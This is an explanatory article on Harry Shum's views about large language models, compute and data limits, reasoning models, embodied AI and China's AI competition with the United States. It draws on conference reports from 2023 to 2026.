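# Harry Shum's views on large language models and AGI after ChatGPT

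## Who is Harry Shum, and what does he think ChatGPT changed?

Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang, 沈向洋) is a Chinese computer scientist who led artificial intelligence (AI) and research at Microsoft. He now chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and a research institute in Shenzhen. He was born in Nanjing in 1966, finished a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996, and joined Microsoft Research the same year. His research was in computer vision and graphics, particularly image-based rendering, which produces new views of a scene from photographs instead of from a full geometric model. He ran Microsoft's Beijing laboratory from 2004 and led development of its search engine, later Bing, from 2007. He became an executive vice president in 2013. From 2016 he headed the AI and Research Group, where, according to HKUST, he drove the company's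 overall AI strategy.

Shum left Microsoft in February 2020 and founded the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA) in Shenzhen. IDEA's *CONFERENCE AGENDA* (2021) lists him as the academy's chairman at its first annual conference, on 22 November 2021. He became chairman of the HKUST council on 6 March 2023, and HKUST announced a second three-year term for him from 6 March 2026. A week into that term, he also became chair of Hong Kong's government-owned AI research and development institute, according to the official notice *AI R&D institute board appointed* (2026).

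These posts give him a stake in much of what he says about AI. IDEA研究院's *会议手册* (2025), the institute's conference handbook, lists its own large models for finance, vision and marketing, and joint laboratories with companies such as the delivery firm Meituan and the property developer Vanke. In 2023 the institute released a chip for confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it, and a company founded that year to sell the technology raised tens of millions of yuan. The institute has products in both programming languages and secure computing, fields that Shum tells audiences deserve another look.

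### What ChatGPT added

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model's probability for the whole is the product of these single predictions:

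P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Chinese speakers usually say "large model" (大模型), a wider term. *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, notes that people disagree over the term's definition but broadly accept that it also covers models of images and other data.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened its models to programmers that June. Such a model continues whatever text it receives, so users needed some skill in wording the opening to get a useful answer. ChatGPT let users converse with the model and added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare sample answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and developers tune the language model to score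 higher. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two months later it had 100 million monthly users. *浅析ChatGPT* (2023), a Chinese journal review, calls this the fastest growth of any consumer application up to then.

### The thin record of 2023

It is hard to establish what Shum thought of this at the time, because the earliest record found of his views on ChatGPT dates from 2024. He held a public conversation with Saifur Rahman, president of the engineers' association IEEE, at the opening of the 2023 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yicai's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation in the Age of AI* (2023) describes the subject as cooperation between scientists and reports no remark by Shum on ChatGPT. No reliable report of his talk at the November 2023 IDEA Conference was found either. The institute's handbook later described 2023 as the year language models swept the world while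 IDEA showed what vision models could do by counting grains of rice, but that may not be what he said in the talk.

A few of Shum's remarks on language models in general are on record from a 2023 symposium in Hong Kong, where he talked with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun argued that AI platforms had to be open source. Shum agreed that open source was "a good thing" but, as HKUST reported, expected companies to split over it according to their place in the market. He thought the leader had a financial reason to keep its model closed, while the runner-up had to choose between opening its model and competing directly. His colleagues were already working on agents, models that carry out a task in several steps with the help of tools. In a lecture on 9 November 2023, announced by HKUST(GZ) (2023), the university's Guangzhou campus, IDEA's chair scientist Jiaxing Zhang described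 language models as the "cognitive core" of such systems.

### Better interaction or greater intelligence?

At the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a technology conference in Shanghai, Shum asked on 5 September 2024 how much of the shock of large models came from the way people and computers now interact, and how much from progress in machine intelligence. *沈向洋外滩大会分享:人工智能的颠覆性力量逐步显化* (2024), a report by the news site Huanqiu (环球网), quotes the question but no direct answer. It also summarises his history of how people use computers, which runs from the graphical interface to search, then recommendation, then dialogue, with large models driving the next round of change.

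Each of those steps reduces the work the user has to do. With a graphical interface, people can point at what they want instead of memorising commands. With search, they don't need to know where something is kept, and with a recommendation feed, they don't need to ask at all. In dialogue, they can make a complicated request in their own words and correct it as they go. Seen this way, ChatGPT continues a line of development some forty years old, and part of the astonishment in 2022 was at how easy a powerful program had become to use.

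The case for interaction is fairly good. GPT-3 had been available for more than two years without attracting anything like ChatGPT's audience, and the chat window was the most visible difference. But ChatGPT also ran on a later model than the original GPT-3, and training on human feedback had changed how it behaved. Apple's Siri also suggests that interaction alone wasn't enough. It had offered conversation since 2011, but it understood too little to be very useful and wasn't widely seen as a turning point in machine intelligence. Useful dialogue seems to have required both a way to talk to the machine and a machine that understood enough, which may be why Shum left his question open.

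Shum himself favored work on human-computer interaction. He recommended *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2015 book by the technology journalist John Markoff about the long rivalry between researchers trying to build machines that could stand in for people and researchers trying to extend what people can do. In remarks quoted by 环球网, Shum drew the lesson that the real winners in computing over the decades had been those who worked on human-computer interaction, and that any technology ultimately exists to help people use machines better. He said he agreed, and that developers should keep asking what AI is for.

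This account oversimplifies the history a little. Search and recommendation products won their markets largely through how they ranked results. Shum had reason to know this, because Bing's search box looked much like Google's, yet Google kept most of the market. A good interface clearly wasn't enough, though distribution and habit explain part of Google's lead.

Shum favoured intelligence augmentation, or IA, the use of computers to extend what people can do rather than replace them. He wanted AI and IA to advance together. The Huanqiu report's definition of IA as a human-centred path built on collaboration reads as the reporter's explanation, but the remarks on Markoff are Shum's own. IA is difficult to use as a guide because the same system can extend one person's abilities and replace another person. For example, a program that fills in forms helps the person who submits them and replaces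 the clerk who used to fill them in. Shum's principle is that developers should think about purpose, but it doesn't specify whose purpose should count in a case like this.

In the same talk he also called for responsible AI and new frameworks of governance, a theme he has returned to since.

### How agents would arrive

Shum was more practical about agents. He said that turning the vision into a working product meant starting from a need, understanding thoroughly what the model can and cannot do, and building a workflow in which AI is deeply involved. He thought technology, engineering and the market would have to adjust to one another over time before people got a service that was better than they had expected. He did not expect one miraculous model to replace every workflow overnight.

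Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports his view of how agents get built. 智东西's *欢迎黄仁勋归来！沈向洋近3小时硬核演讲，灵巧手是人类在AI面前最后的尊严* (2026), a report by the technology outlet Zhidx on the IDEA Conference of 24 November 2026, describes agents that already handle everyday tasks. It explains how much they depend on the "harness", the software around a model that divides up the task, calls the tools and checks the result. For instance, an agent applying for jobs reads and rewrites a CV, searches the vacancies and submits documents through a browser. A better model helps at every stage, but somebody still has to build the stages and decide what the agent is allowed to access.

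One result presented at that conference is harder to reconcile with gradual progress. Yao Song, an entrepreneur who spoke there, described a test on a complex robot task. His team kept π0.5, a model that controls robots, for the physical movements and added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to plan and supervise. The success rate rose from 11% to 92.63%. Such a large gain from putting a strong general model in charge of an existing system is closer to the sudden leap Shum had played down. But the system needed 32 seconds for every frame, and a single test cost $140,000. That is too slow and expensive for a production line, and reducing those figures is the slow work between engineering and market that Shum had in mind. This was also one team's test of one task, so it can't show how fast agents in general are advancing.

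By then Shum's account of the shock had also changed. Looking back over the year, he named mathematics, programming and video generation as the fields where AI had most affected people's work and lives. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, and a better chat interface doesn't explain that. If he asked his 2024 question again with these examples in mind, he would have to give machine intelligence the larger share, though Zhidx does not report him drawing that conclusion.

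Shum said he was struck even more by a remark from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world of AI is folded. About a billion people have used large models, some 20 million have used them in fields such as mathematics and programming, and perhaps 5,000 have access to the most advanced ones. Shum admitted that he might not be among the 5,000. The figures are rough, but they help with his old question, since most of the billion first encountered large models as a new way of talking to a computer, and far fewer have seen what the strongest models can do.

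### From Windows to basic software

In the November 2026 talk, Shum repeated his history of interaction, this time tying it to eras of computing. The personal computer had Windows, the internet had search, and the mobile phone had recommendation. AI brings natural interaction, which he said makes new demands on applications and the software underneath them. He therefore advised researchers in computing and mathematics who wonder what is left for them to do that they should rethink basic software, the layer on which other programs depend. His examples were programming languages and secure computing.

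Others had compared large models to computing platforms before Shum. In June 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, called large models the operating system of AI. According to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *2023夏季达沃斯|张亚勤:AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心* (2023), he likened them to Windows and Linux on the personal computer and iOS and Android on the phone, and expected them to remake everything from chips to applications. In Zhang's version the model is the platform, so the advantage would seem to go to whoever builds the best one. Shum treats natural interaction as the new condition and looks for openings in the layers below, where an institute without a leading model can still compete.

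IDEA showed two such products that day. One was MoonBit 1.0, a general programming language designed for agents. 智东西 reports that the MoonBit team had Opus 5.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, write a database engine in both MoonBit and the established language Rust, and ran the comparison three times. The two versions passed a similar share of 500 tests, more than 200 of them hidden, and writing the MoonBit version took 12% fewer tokens. In a separate trial on several hundred software packages, MoonBit compiled in about a tenth of the time Rust needed.

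The token savings are a weak reason to change languages, because they come from three runs of one kind of program by MoonBit's own developers. The similar pass rates count somewhat against Shum's thesis, because they suggest that a strong model already copes well with existing basic software. Fast compilation is a better argument, since an agent may rebuild a program many times before it works. The best argument is probably checking, because agents now produce more code than people can review line by line, a problem that hardly existed when programmers wrote their own code. MoonBit lets a developer state what a program may take in and what it should return. AI then helps write a proof that the code complies, and a separate tool verifies the proof. The language can also restrict what generated code can access on the machine.

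Still, the institute began MoonBit in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the discovery of natural interaction can't have started the project, though it strengthened the case for it.

The other product was a prototype security device for agents. Before anything goes to a cloud model, the device removes sensitive details that the task does not need. It also keeps passwords and runs tools on the user's own equipment. A patient could submit a medical file, for example, and the cloud model would receive only what it needed to answer. The device uses three main chips, and its parts cost less than 1,000 yuan.

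Outside IDEA, the best support for Shum's claim comes from Microsoft, his former employer. On 7 October 2026 the company presented a plan for Windows 11 called "hybrid intelligence", which combines AI in the cloud with computing on the user's machine, according to *微软勾勒Win11未来* (2026) from the technology site IT之家 (ITHome). At the same event the chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of bringing the ideas behind the company's AI products into Windows. The headline of IT之家's *纳德拉：Agent 365、Microsoft IQ和Copilot将成为微软AI布局的关键支点* (2026) names Agent 365, Microsoft IQ and Copilot as central to its strategy. Microsoft, which owns the first platform in Shum's sequence, therefore also thinks that AI calls for changes to the operating system. But it plans to make those changes inside Windows, so a newcomer's device for splitting work between the user's desk and the cloud may have to compete with something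 that comes with the computer.

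## What does he say stands between large models and AGI?

At the IDEA Conference in November 2024, Shum explained AI's progress in terms of compute, algorithms and data. Compute means the calculation used to train or run a model, and the chips that supply it. This is his most detailed account of what large models need to improve, though he did not present the three as conditions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In 2026 he returned to data to explain why robots lag so far behind.

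### Compute

The growth rates behind his argument come from his Shanghai talk two months earlier. According to *Eight Thoughts on the Age of Large Models* (2024), an unsigned English repost, he said that demand for compute had grown sixfold to sevenfold a year from 2010 and that growth had since slowed to fourfold a year. At the slower rate, demand would still grow slightly more than a millionfold in ten years (4¹⁰).

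Shum compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months at the same price. Doubling every 18 months gives about a hundredfold increase in ten years. Huang's law, Nvidia's more optimistic rule that its graphics processors double their performance every year, gives about a thousandfold increase.

Moore's law describes a single chip, so the comparison doesn't refute it. Training compute also grows because developers buy more chips and run them for longer. If chips double in performance every 18 months, they improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and the number of chips multiplied by the running time has to grow about 2.5 times a year to account for the rest. A large part of the growth therefore comes from spending, and investors could end it even if engineers hit no technical limit. Shum understood this. He joked in Shanghai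 that a company without 10,000 GPUs could hardly call itself a large-model company, and in November he attributed the 300-fold rise in Nvidia's market value over ten years mainly to the industry's demand for compute.

Outside estimates support his growth rate fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated in May 2024 that training compute for notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That is close to Shum's recent figure and below his earlier one. By 2025, Epoch estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

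He also had an explanation for why compute grows faster than the models themselves. In China Electronics News's *合成数据成未来大模型训练关键* (2024), he says that as models go from tens of billions of parameters to hundreds of billions and then trillions, the data has to grow as well, so the demand for compute rises "quadratically" (平方级). A standard rule of thumb shows where the square comes from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

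For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Doubling only the parameters doubles the compute, while doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples it to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

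By the same rule, his joke about 10,000 GPUs looks reasonable. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 of them would need almost a year.

Training compute grows with the square of the parameter count only if developers choose to increase the data in step with the parameters. They have good reason to, because researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that scaling both in about equal proportion makes the best use of a given compute budget. But many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula for training compute. A trillion-parameter model of this kind can take far less compute to train than Shum's remark suggests.

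### Data

If every larger model needs more text, the text may run out. China Electronics News puts the training data at 2 trillion tokens for GPT-3 and 20 trillion for GPT-4, roughly all the cleaned internet data anyone could then find, with 200 trillion projected for GPT-5. These figures are doubtful, since OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reports training on 300 billion tokens and the company has never published a figure for GPT-4. The repost of the Shanghai talk gives the sizes in terabytes instead, with 2 for GPT-3, 12 for GPT-4 and 200 for GPT-5.

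Shum equated a trillion tokens with 5 million books, and a university graduate's learning with about 1,000 books, or 180 million tokens. (The newspaper also gives a total of 2.1 billion tokens for all the books in history, presumably a misprint, since by its own conversion that is only about 10,500 books.) On these figures GPT-4 took in about 110,000 times as much text as a graduate. The comparison is a little unfair, since a graduate has also spent two decades seeing and handling things. But it suggests that text is running short partly because models lack better ways to learn from it.

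Shum concluded that the internet no longer held enough high-quality data and that AI would have to produce its own to advance. Epoch expected the shortage to come later. In June 2024 it estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. GPT-4's 20 trillion tokens would be about 7% of that stock. Shum and Epoch disagreed less than this implies, because Shum was talking about cleaned data that a developer could readily get, and a GPT-5 of the size he projected would have used two-thirds of Epoch's stock by itself.

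His remedy was synthetic data, which is generated by a model or program rather than collected from people. He warned against producing it blindly. He said developers should first collect real data and use it to build a "context graph", a map of how the material connects, and only then generate new training examples. This order matters because a model that trains on its own unchecked output mostly repeats what it already knows, including its mistakes. Real data and explicit logical relations provide a standard outside the model for the new examples to match.

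He thought this could be the next ten-billion-dollar problem for start-ups, and IDEA had a product ready. The institute said its DataMaker platform had raised the accuracy of models' reasoning by more than 25.4% and cut costs by 85.7% on average. Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the tests, the models or the baseline. For example, the accuracy figure could fit a rise from 40% to 51% correct or from 60% to 86%.

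Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, shared the worry but proposed a different solution. In China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), he says that AI is starting to reach the limits of human data and should learn continually from experience. Sutton wants systems to find things out for themselves, whereas DataMaker extends what people have already written. The algorithm that most impressed Shum in 2024 was a step toward Sutton's approach.

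### Reasoning models

OpenAI had used that algorithm in o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024. Shum said that since the Transformer architecture appeared in 2017, the field had largely added data and compute to the same design. GPT models compress their data and answer immediately, whereas o1 learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Shum called this a paradigm shift.

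In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times and a checker scores the results, for example by comparing a final answer with the correct one or running a program's tests. Training then makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Shum pointed out that AlphaGo had used reinforcement learning to beat the world's best Go players years before. He saw o1's generality as new, since it could handle programming, physics and chemistry, while AlphaGo could only play Go. He was sure this approach would bring stunning breakthroughs within a few years.

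His prediction came true sooner than "a few years" might suggest. By the autumn of 2026, he himself was listing breakthroughs in mathematical proof and theoretical computer science.

Reasoning models also complicate both of his other claims. The rule for training compute leaves out the computation needed to use a model, which is about two operations per parameter for every token it writes. With 100 billion parameters, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ operations. If the same model reasons for 50,000 tokens first, the answer takes about a hundred times as many. According to 李 (2025), in *2025外滩大会*, Zhang Hongjiang, another Chinese computer scientist, argued in 2025 that the old scaling law still held and that reasoning models had added a second one for inference. An anecdote from Shum in 网易's *沈向洋刚讲了好多AI非共识啊* (2026) is consistent with this. He met a young quantum computing researcher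 at a big Silicon Valley company who spends more than $1 million a month on compute.

A problem with a checkable answer can produce useful training material without anyone writing out the solution. This eases the data limit Shum described, but only where answers are easy to check. Mathematics and programming, two of the three fields he singled out in November 2026, meet that condition. The third, video generation, has an enormous supply of existing recordings. Physical work has neither advantage, because few people have recorded it in a form robots can use, and every attempt takes time and may break something.

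### Does AGI need a body?

In his 31 October 2026 talk "Physical AI: The Third Wave of AGI", Shum described the first wave as digital AI, which moved from understanding to generating text, images and video. The second was agents, which moved from conversation to carrying out tasks. The third is embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. China Science Daily's *沈向洋：灵巧手是具身智能技术复杂度的“珠峰”* (2026) reports his view that no single model will be enough for embodied AI. A robot has to perceive, understand, decide, act and learn from the result in a continuous loop, which requires sensors, control, communications and hardware as well as AI.

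This is the closest he has come to saying what AGI is. In the reported talks of 2024 and 2026, he neither defines the term nor gives a date for it. He does name the combination of generation and understanding as the key path to AGI, according to the repost of his Shanghai talk.

The missing definition matters because his argument about robots depends on it. If AGI means doing most intellectual work as well as people, a machine that proves theorems but can't make a bed may still qualify, and embodied AI is a separate project. If it means doing most of what people do, including nursing and plumbing, then robots are the main thing missing. The title of the October talk suggests the broader meaning. It also suggests that Shum thinks AGI arrives in stages, in which case a single date would make little sense.

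He may also have been cautious because of problems he described in Shanghai. He said that people still understood little about intelligence, that deep learning lacked robustness, and that nobody had explained mathematically why new abilities emerged in a model like GPT-3. The year before, he had brought scientists together at HKUST to work on that last question. The breakthroughs since he spoke show that engineers can make a lot of progress without such a theory, but it would still help them judge how much further the same methods will go.

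### Robots, data and world models

智东西 reported from the IDEA Conference of 24 November 2026 that AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet robots were still clumsy at folding a quilt. Shum thought a direct cause was the lack of data from real physical interaction. He divided the difficulties of embodied AI into data, brain (the model), body and ecosystem.

Shum said that embodied AI had not yet reached even the amount of data used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot (智元), gave a consistent estimate in July 2026, saying that embodied AI might have less than one ten-thousandth of the data behind the leading language models, according to 华尔街见闻's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* (2026). Using Shum's figure of 20 trillion tokens for GPT-4, that would be less than 2 billion tokens, while GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text came to roughly 10 billion.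 A token of text and a moment of movement aren't really comparable, so this only shows that the two men have a similar gap in mind.

Shum described three ways to close the gap in robot data. An operator can steer a real robot by remote control, which records the robot's exact movements but occupies a robot and a person. People can record their own work with cameras, glasses and gloves, which is cheaper, but human hands differ from robot hands. Developers can also simulate the task, but the simulated physics may be wrong. He expected real and simulated data to complement each other.

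IDEA's Zhang Lei presented GeoTwin, a system that processes video of people from a camera worn on the head or body. This is hard because the system has to recover the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand, including points hidden from view, and separate the hand's movement from the camera's. Zhang's team tested what the model had learned by having a robot do a manicure, which takes many steps in a very small space and also shows how the model recovers from mistakes.

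Yao Maoqing thought robots might need 100 million hours of data before they could follow open-ended instructions and do everyday tasks out of the box. At 2,000 hours per person a year, recording that much would take 50,000 people one year. This would be expensive, but large companies could pay for it if they thought the result was worth it. In that respect, the shortage of robot data is less absolute than the shortage of text, because people can record far more physical work than they have so far.

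Shum's hopes for the brain rest on world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. He particularly favours what he calls operable world models, which guide a robot through a task instead of only generating video. He had already said in 2024 that the physics of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was too unreliable for a complete world model. Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, similarly said in 郭添's *智源大会最清醒的一句话* (2026) that a video model can show pigs flying beside an aeroplane because it has learned from films and doesn't understand gravity.

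A robot also needs to know what its own actions will do. In symbols, it needs a model of

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

the probability of the next state of the world given the present state s and an action a. With such a model, a robot facing a cup at the edge of a table can compare the likely results of pushing it, lifting it and leaving it alone before it moves. A model that only continues a video gives the robot no way to ask about those alternatives. Zhang Lei treats this as a matter of definition: in the headline of 雷峰网's *对话 IDEA 张磊*, a model that doesn't take actions as input isn't a world model at all.

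Shum added that the model must first recognise and separate objects, a task close to his old field of computer vision. The example at the conference came from a joint laboratory between HKUST and the carmaker BYD, where researchers record people charging electric cars, use the recordings to improve a world model, and have the model work out the steps a robot would need. They test the result on a real machine. Shum saw uses on car production lines and at dealerships, where the objects are familiar. Wang was more cautious about the field in general and thought world models needed at least several more years.

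### The hand and the forecasts

Shum considers the hand the hardest part of the body to build. In October he called it the Everest of embodied AI, and in November he said that in the face of AI, "the dexterous hand is humanity's last dignity". The human hand has 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and by his count tens of thousands of sensors. A robot's hand has to combine dexterity, strength and sensing with durability, low cost and easy repair. These requirements conflict, since more motors and sensors make a hand more capable but also more expensive and easier to break. 智东西 cites Tesla, whose robot programme stalled for a time mainly because of the hand.

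Shum also said that almost a third of the brain's computing power goes to controlling the hands. That looks like a loose version of the better-established fact that the hands take up a large share of the motor cortex, which is only a small part of the brain.

The remark about dignity was more a rueful joke than a thesis, but he does believe that robots can't turn from "performers" into "workers" without dexterous manipulation. He also called dexterity the core threshold for progress in surgical robots. They are an awkward example, however, because they already do delicate work with small jointed instruments that look nothing like a hand. Many factory jobs need only a gripper. A humanlike hand matters most where a robot has to use tools and rooms designed for people. The closer the hand is to ours, the more directly a robot can also learn from recordings of human work, so Shum's problems of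 data and body partly overlap.

He used "ecosystem" largely to mean the mature supply chain that cars and computers have but robots lack, and he expected Shenzhen to develop one first. The forecasts under this heading in 智东西 are the entrepreneur Yao Song's, as is the robot test with GPT-6 Astra. Yao thought embodied AI would take longer to develop than large models and that the first wave of enthusiasm was already subsiding. He expected a second peak in two to three years, as robots improved in open and complex settings, and a commercial peak in some industries in five to six years. Simple jobs such as picking up and putting down objects would come first, especially where labour is scarce or the work is dangerous.

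Others expect faster progress. Panellists at the July forum where Yao Maoqing spoke said robots would reach their "ChatGPT moment" in two to five years. 网易 mentions a forecast at the IDEA Conference that a "GPT-3.5 moment" was only months away, but doesn't attribute it to Shum. Such forecasts depend heavily on how the moment is defined. Yao's definition requires a basic success rate of 70% to 80% on common tasks, so a robot could meet it and still fail one attempt in four. His company already reports a 99.99% success rate on an electronics production line, where the task hardly varies.

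## How does he describe China's position in the large-model race?

Shum was already comparing China with the United States when he worked at Microsoft. *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent advance China’s AI development goals, says Microsoft research head*, a South China Morning Post article from about 2017, reports him as saying that mainland China may be narrowing the gap in advanced AI research, led by its three largest internet companies. That comparison is the reporter's paraphrase, and Shum's quoted remarks are about business. He called AI "probably the greatest business opportunity of our time" and said every major technology company had joined the race.

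The trend he described continued, though two of the Chinese companies that did most to narrow the gap, DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not exist until 2023. He gave a fuller comparison at a summit in Hong Kong on 27 June 2025, dividing the competition into chips, algorithms and applications, according to the South China Morning Post's coverage page *Harry Shum Heung-yeung*. He said the United States was "clearly" still "far ahead" in chips, while China was catching up fast in algorithms. He was most hopeful about applications, where he saw "a very good chance of achieving truly remarkable innovations", as quoted in tech360.tv's *China Closes AI Algorithm Gap With US Despite Chip Shortfall* (2025).

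### "Without cards there are no feelings"

Shum's best-known remark on chips is a joke he made at the IDEA Conference in November 2024. He said that talking about "cards" hurts feelings, but without cards there are no feelings. Cards (卡) are the graphics cards used to train large models, and the joke adapts a Chinese saying that talking about money hurts feelings.

The subject was painful because of US export controls. In October 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China without a licence, which it was unlikely to grant. Nvidia then designed versions for China that stayed just within the limits, such as the H800, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A year later the US restricted those too. When Shum made his joke, the best Nvidia chip that a mainland company could readily buy was the much weaker H20.

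The policy has since moved back and forth. The US government demanded licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, while continuing to block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. China has also discouraged its companies from relying on Nvidia, so an American licence does not guarantee a sale.

In June 2025 Shum said that the gap in chip production "cannot be bridged in one or two years". Others were more optimistic. Xu Bing, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had expected China to close the computing gap in one to three years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese AI pioneer highlights local chipmakers’ rapid AI progress* (2024). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was "very, very close". In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová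 and Rahman (2025) agreed that Chinese hardware was improving on many measures but still found major bottlenecks.

So far Shum's forecast has held up. In January 2026 Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, named production capacity, software and the lithography machines that print circuits on chips as the main obstacles, GDN Online reported. China had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, but people who knew the project thought it might not produce working chips until 2030. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* goes further than Shum, arguing that the computing gap is widening because China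 lacks funding as well as chips.

Shum was still joking about Nvidia in November 2026. The company had just reinstated Huang as chief executive, and 智东西 reports that Shum opened his talk in Shenzhen by asking the audience to applaud Huang's return.

### How much can algorithms make up?

Shum's answer to the shortage was to look for breakthroughs in algorithms, citing DeepSeek as his example. According to the company's technical report, its V3 model saves computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb for training compute. A model that used all its parameters for every token would need 18 times as many. The final training run took about eight weeks on 2,048 H800 chips.

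DeepSeek had plenty of cards by Chinese standards, though. Its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only a handful of other Chinese companies had as many, and 10,000 is also the threshold in Shum's joke about large-model companies. DeepSeek is good evidence that clever engineering can get more out of a supply of chips, but it does little to show that a company can do without one.

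Estimates of the remaining gap in models have stayed at about three months. In March 2025 the investor and former Google executive Lee Kai-fu told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that China was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. Analysts at the brokerage CLSA also said three months that September. In June 2026 an Alibaba Cloud manager said "100 days", according to the reporter Xinmei Shen (2026). Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The first three figures are opinions, two of them from people with a stake in Chinese AI, so Raschka's calculation deserves the most weight. But his result depends on what the benchmarks measure. On cybersecurity alone, Epoch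 AI put the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months in October 2026.

Three months is a surprisingly short lag given the difference in chips. At the Beijing conference where Yao spoke, one participant guessed that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's. Shum's own figure for the growth in demand for compute is fourfold a year. If progress depended on compute alone and China had R times less of it, the lag in years would be

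log R / log 4

A tenfold disadvantage would then mean a lag of 20 months, and a hundredfold disadvantage more than three years. A three-month lag would correspond to a disadvantage of only about 1.4 times.

Shum's explanation is better algorithms, but there are others. American companies use much of their infrastructure to serve customers and run experiments, so the difference in any single training run is probably smaller than the overall difference. Followers also save effort by learning from the leaders' publications and their models' answers. These savings help a company stay close behind, but they are much less useful to one that wants to lead.

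Talent is the other possible explanation. On a Beijing panel in March 2024, Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, called the compute bottleneck a relatively short-term problem and said that training people mattered most in the long run. Liang reversed that order two years later. Shum's view of talent is known mostly second-hand. Guo Yike, HKUST's provost, told 环球时报, a Chinese newspaper, that Shum often says AI is a field where good students make famous teachers, reversing the proverb that famous teachers make good students. Guo added, apparently speaking for himself, that the field belongs to the young and that researchers shouldn't blame everything on a lack of compute.

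### Who opens a model, and why?

At the same Beijing panel, Li said he strongly agreed with a point Shum had made at a conference the year before, that whether a company opens its models depends on its business strategy and position. According to Li, the best company will definitely keep its model closed, the second-best will too if it wants to compete for first place, and the third and fourth may open theirs to gain an advantage. These remarks come from a machine-assisted translation of the discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

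It is hard to separate Shum's views from Li's in this account. The general principle is clearly Shum's, and later in the panel Li again credits him with the view that companies open models for commercial advantage. HKUST's report of Shum's 2023 conversation with LeCun independently supports the parts about the leader and the runner-up. The third and fourth places appear only in Li's version, as does the word "definitely". In the full translation, a milder statement comes first, that industry leaders "may choose not to open source", but the article's list of highlights omits it. Li also supplies the examples that follow, with OpenAI and Anthropic closed and Meta and Amazon open.

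The leader can charge for a model nobody else has, and would lose that ability by giving it away. A company further back can't charge as much, but an open model may bring it users, outside improvements and sales of its other products. Alibaba, for example, supported open models with free computing power that promoted its cloud business, according to Caixin Global (2024). Baidu, then one of the front-runners in China, kept its models closed. It opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek and Alibaba had overtaken it, which fits the rule.

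DeepSeek's behaviour also fits Shum's account. It released its reasoning model R1 openly in January 2025 while it was behind OpenAI, and its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that month. But Liang had said in 2024 that openness was more a matter of culture than of commerce, so Shum's account of the motive may be too narrow. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model was behind those of the leading American companies but ahead of every other open model, so whether it counts as a leader depends on whether it is compared with all models or only with open ones.

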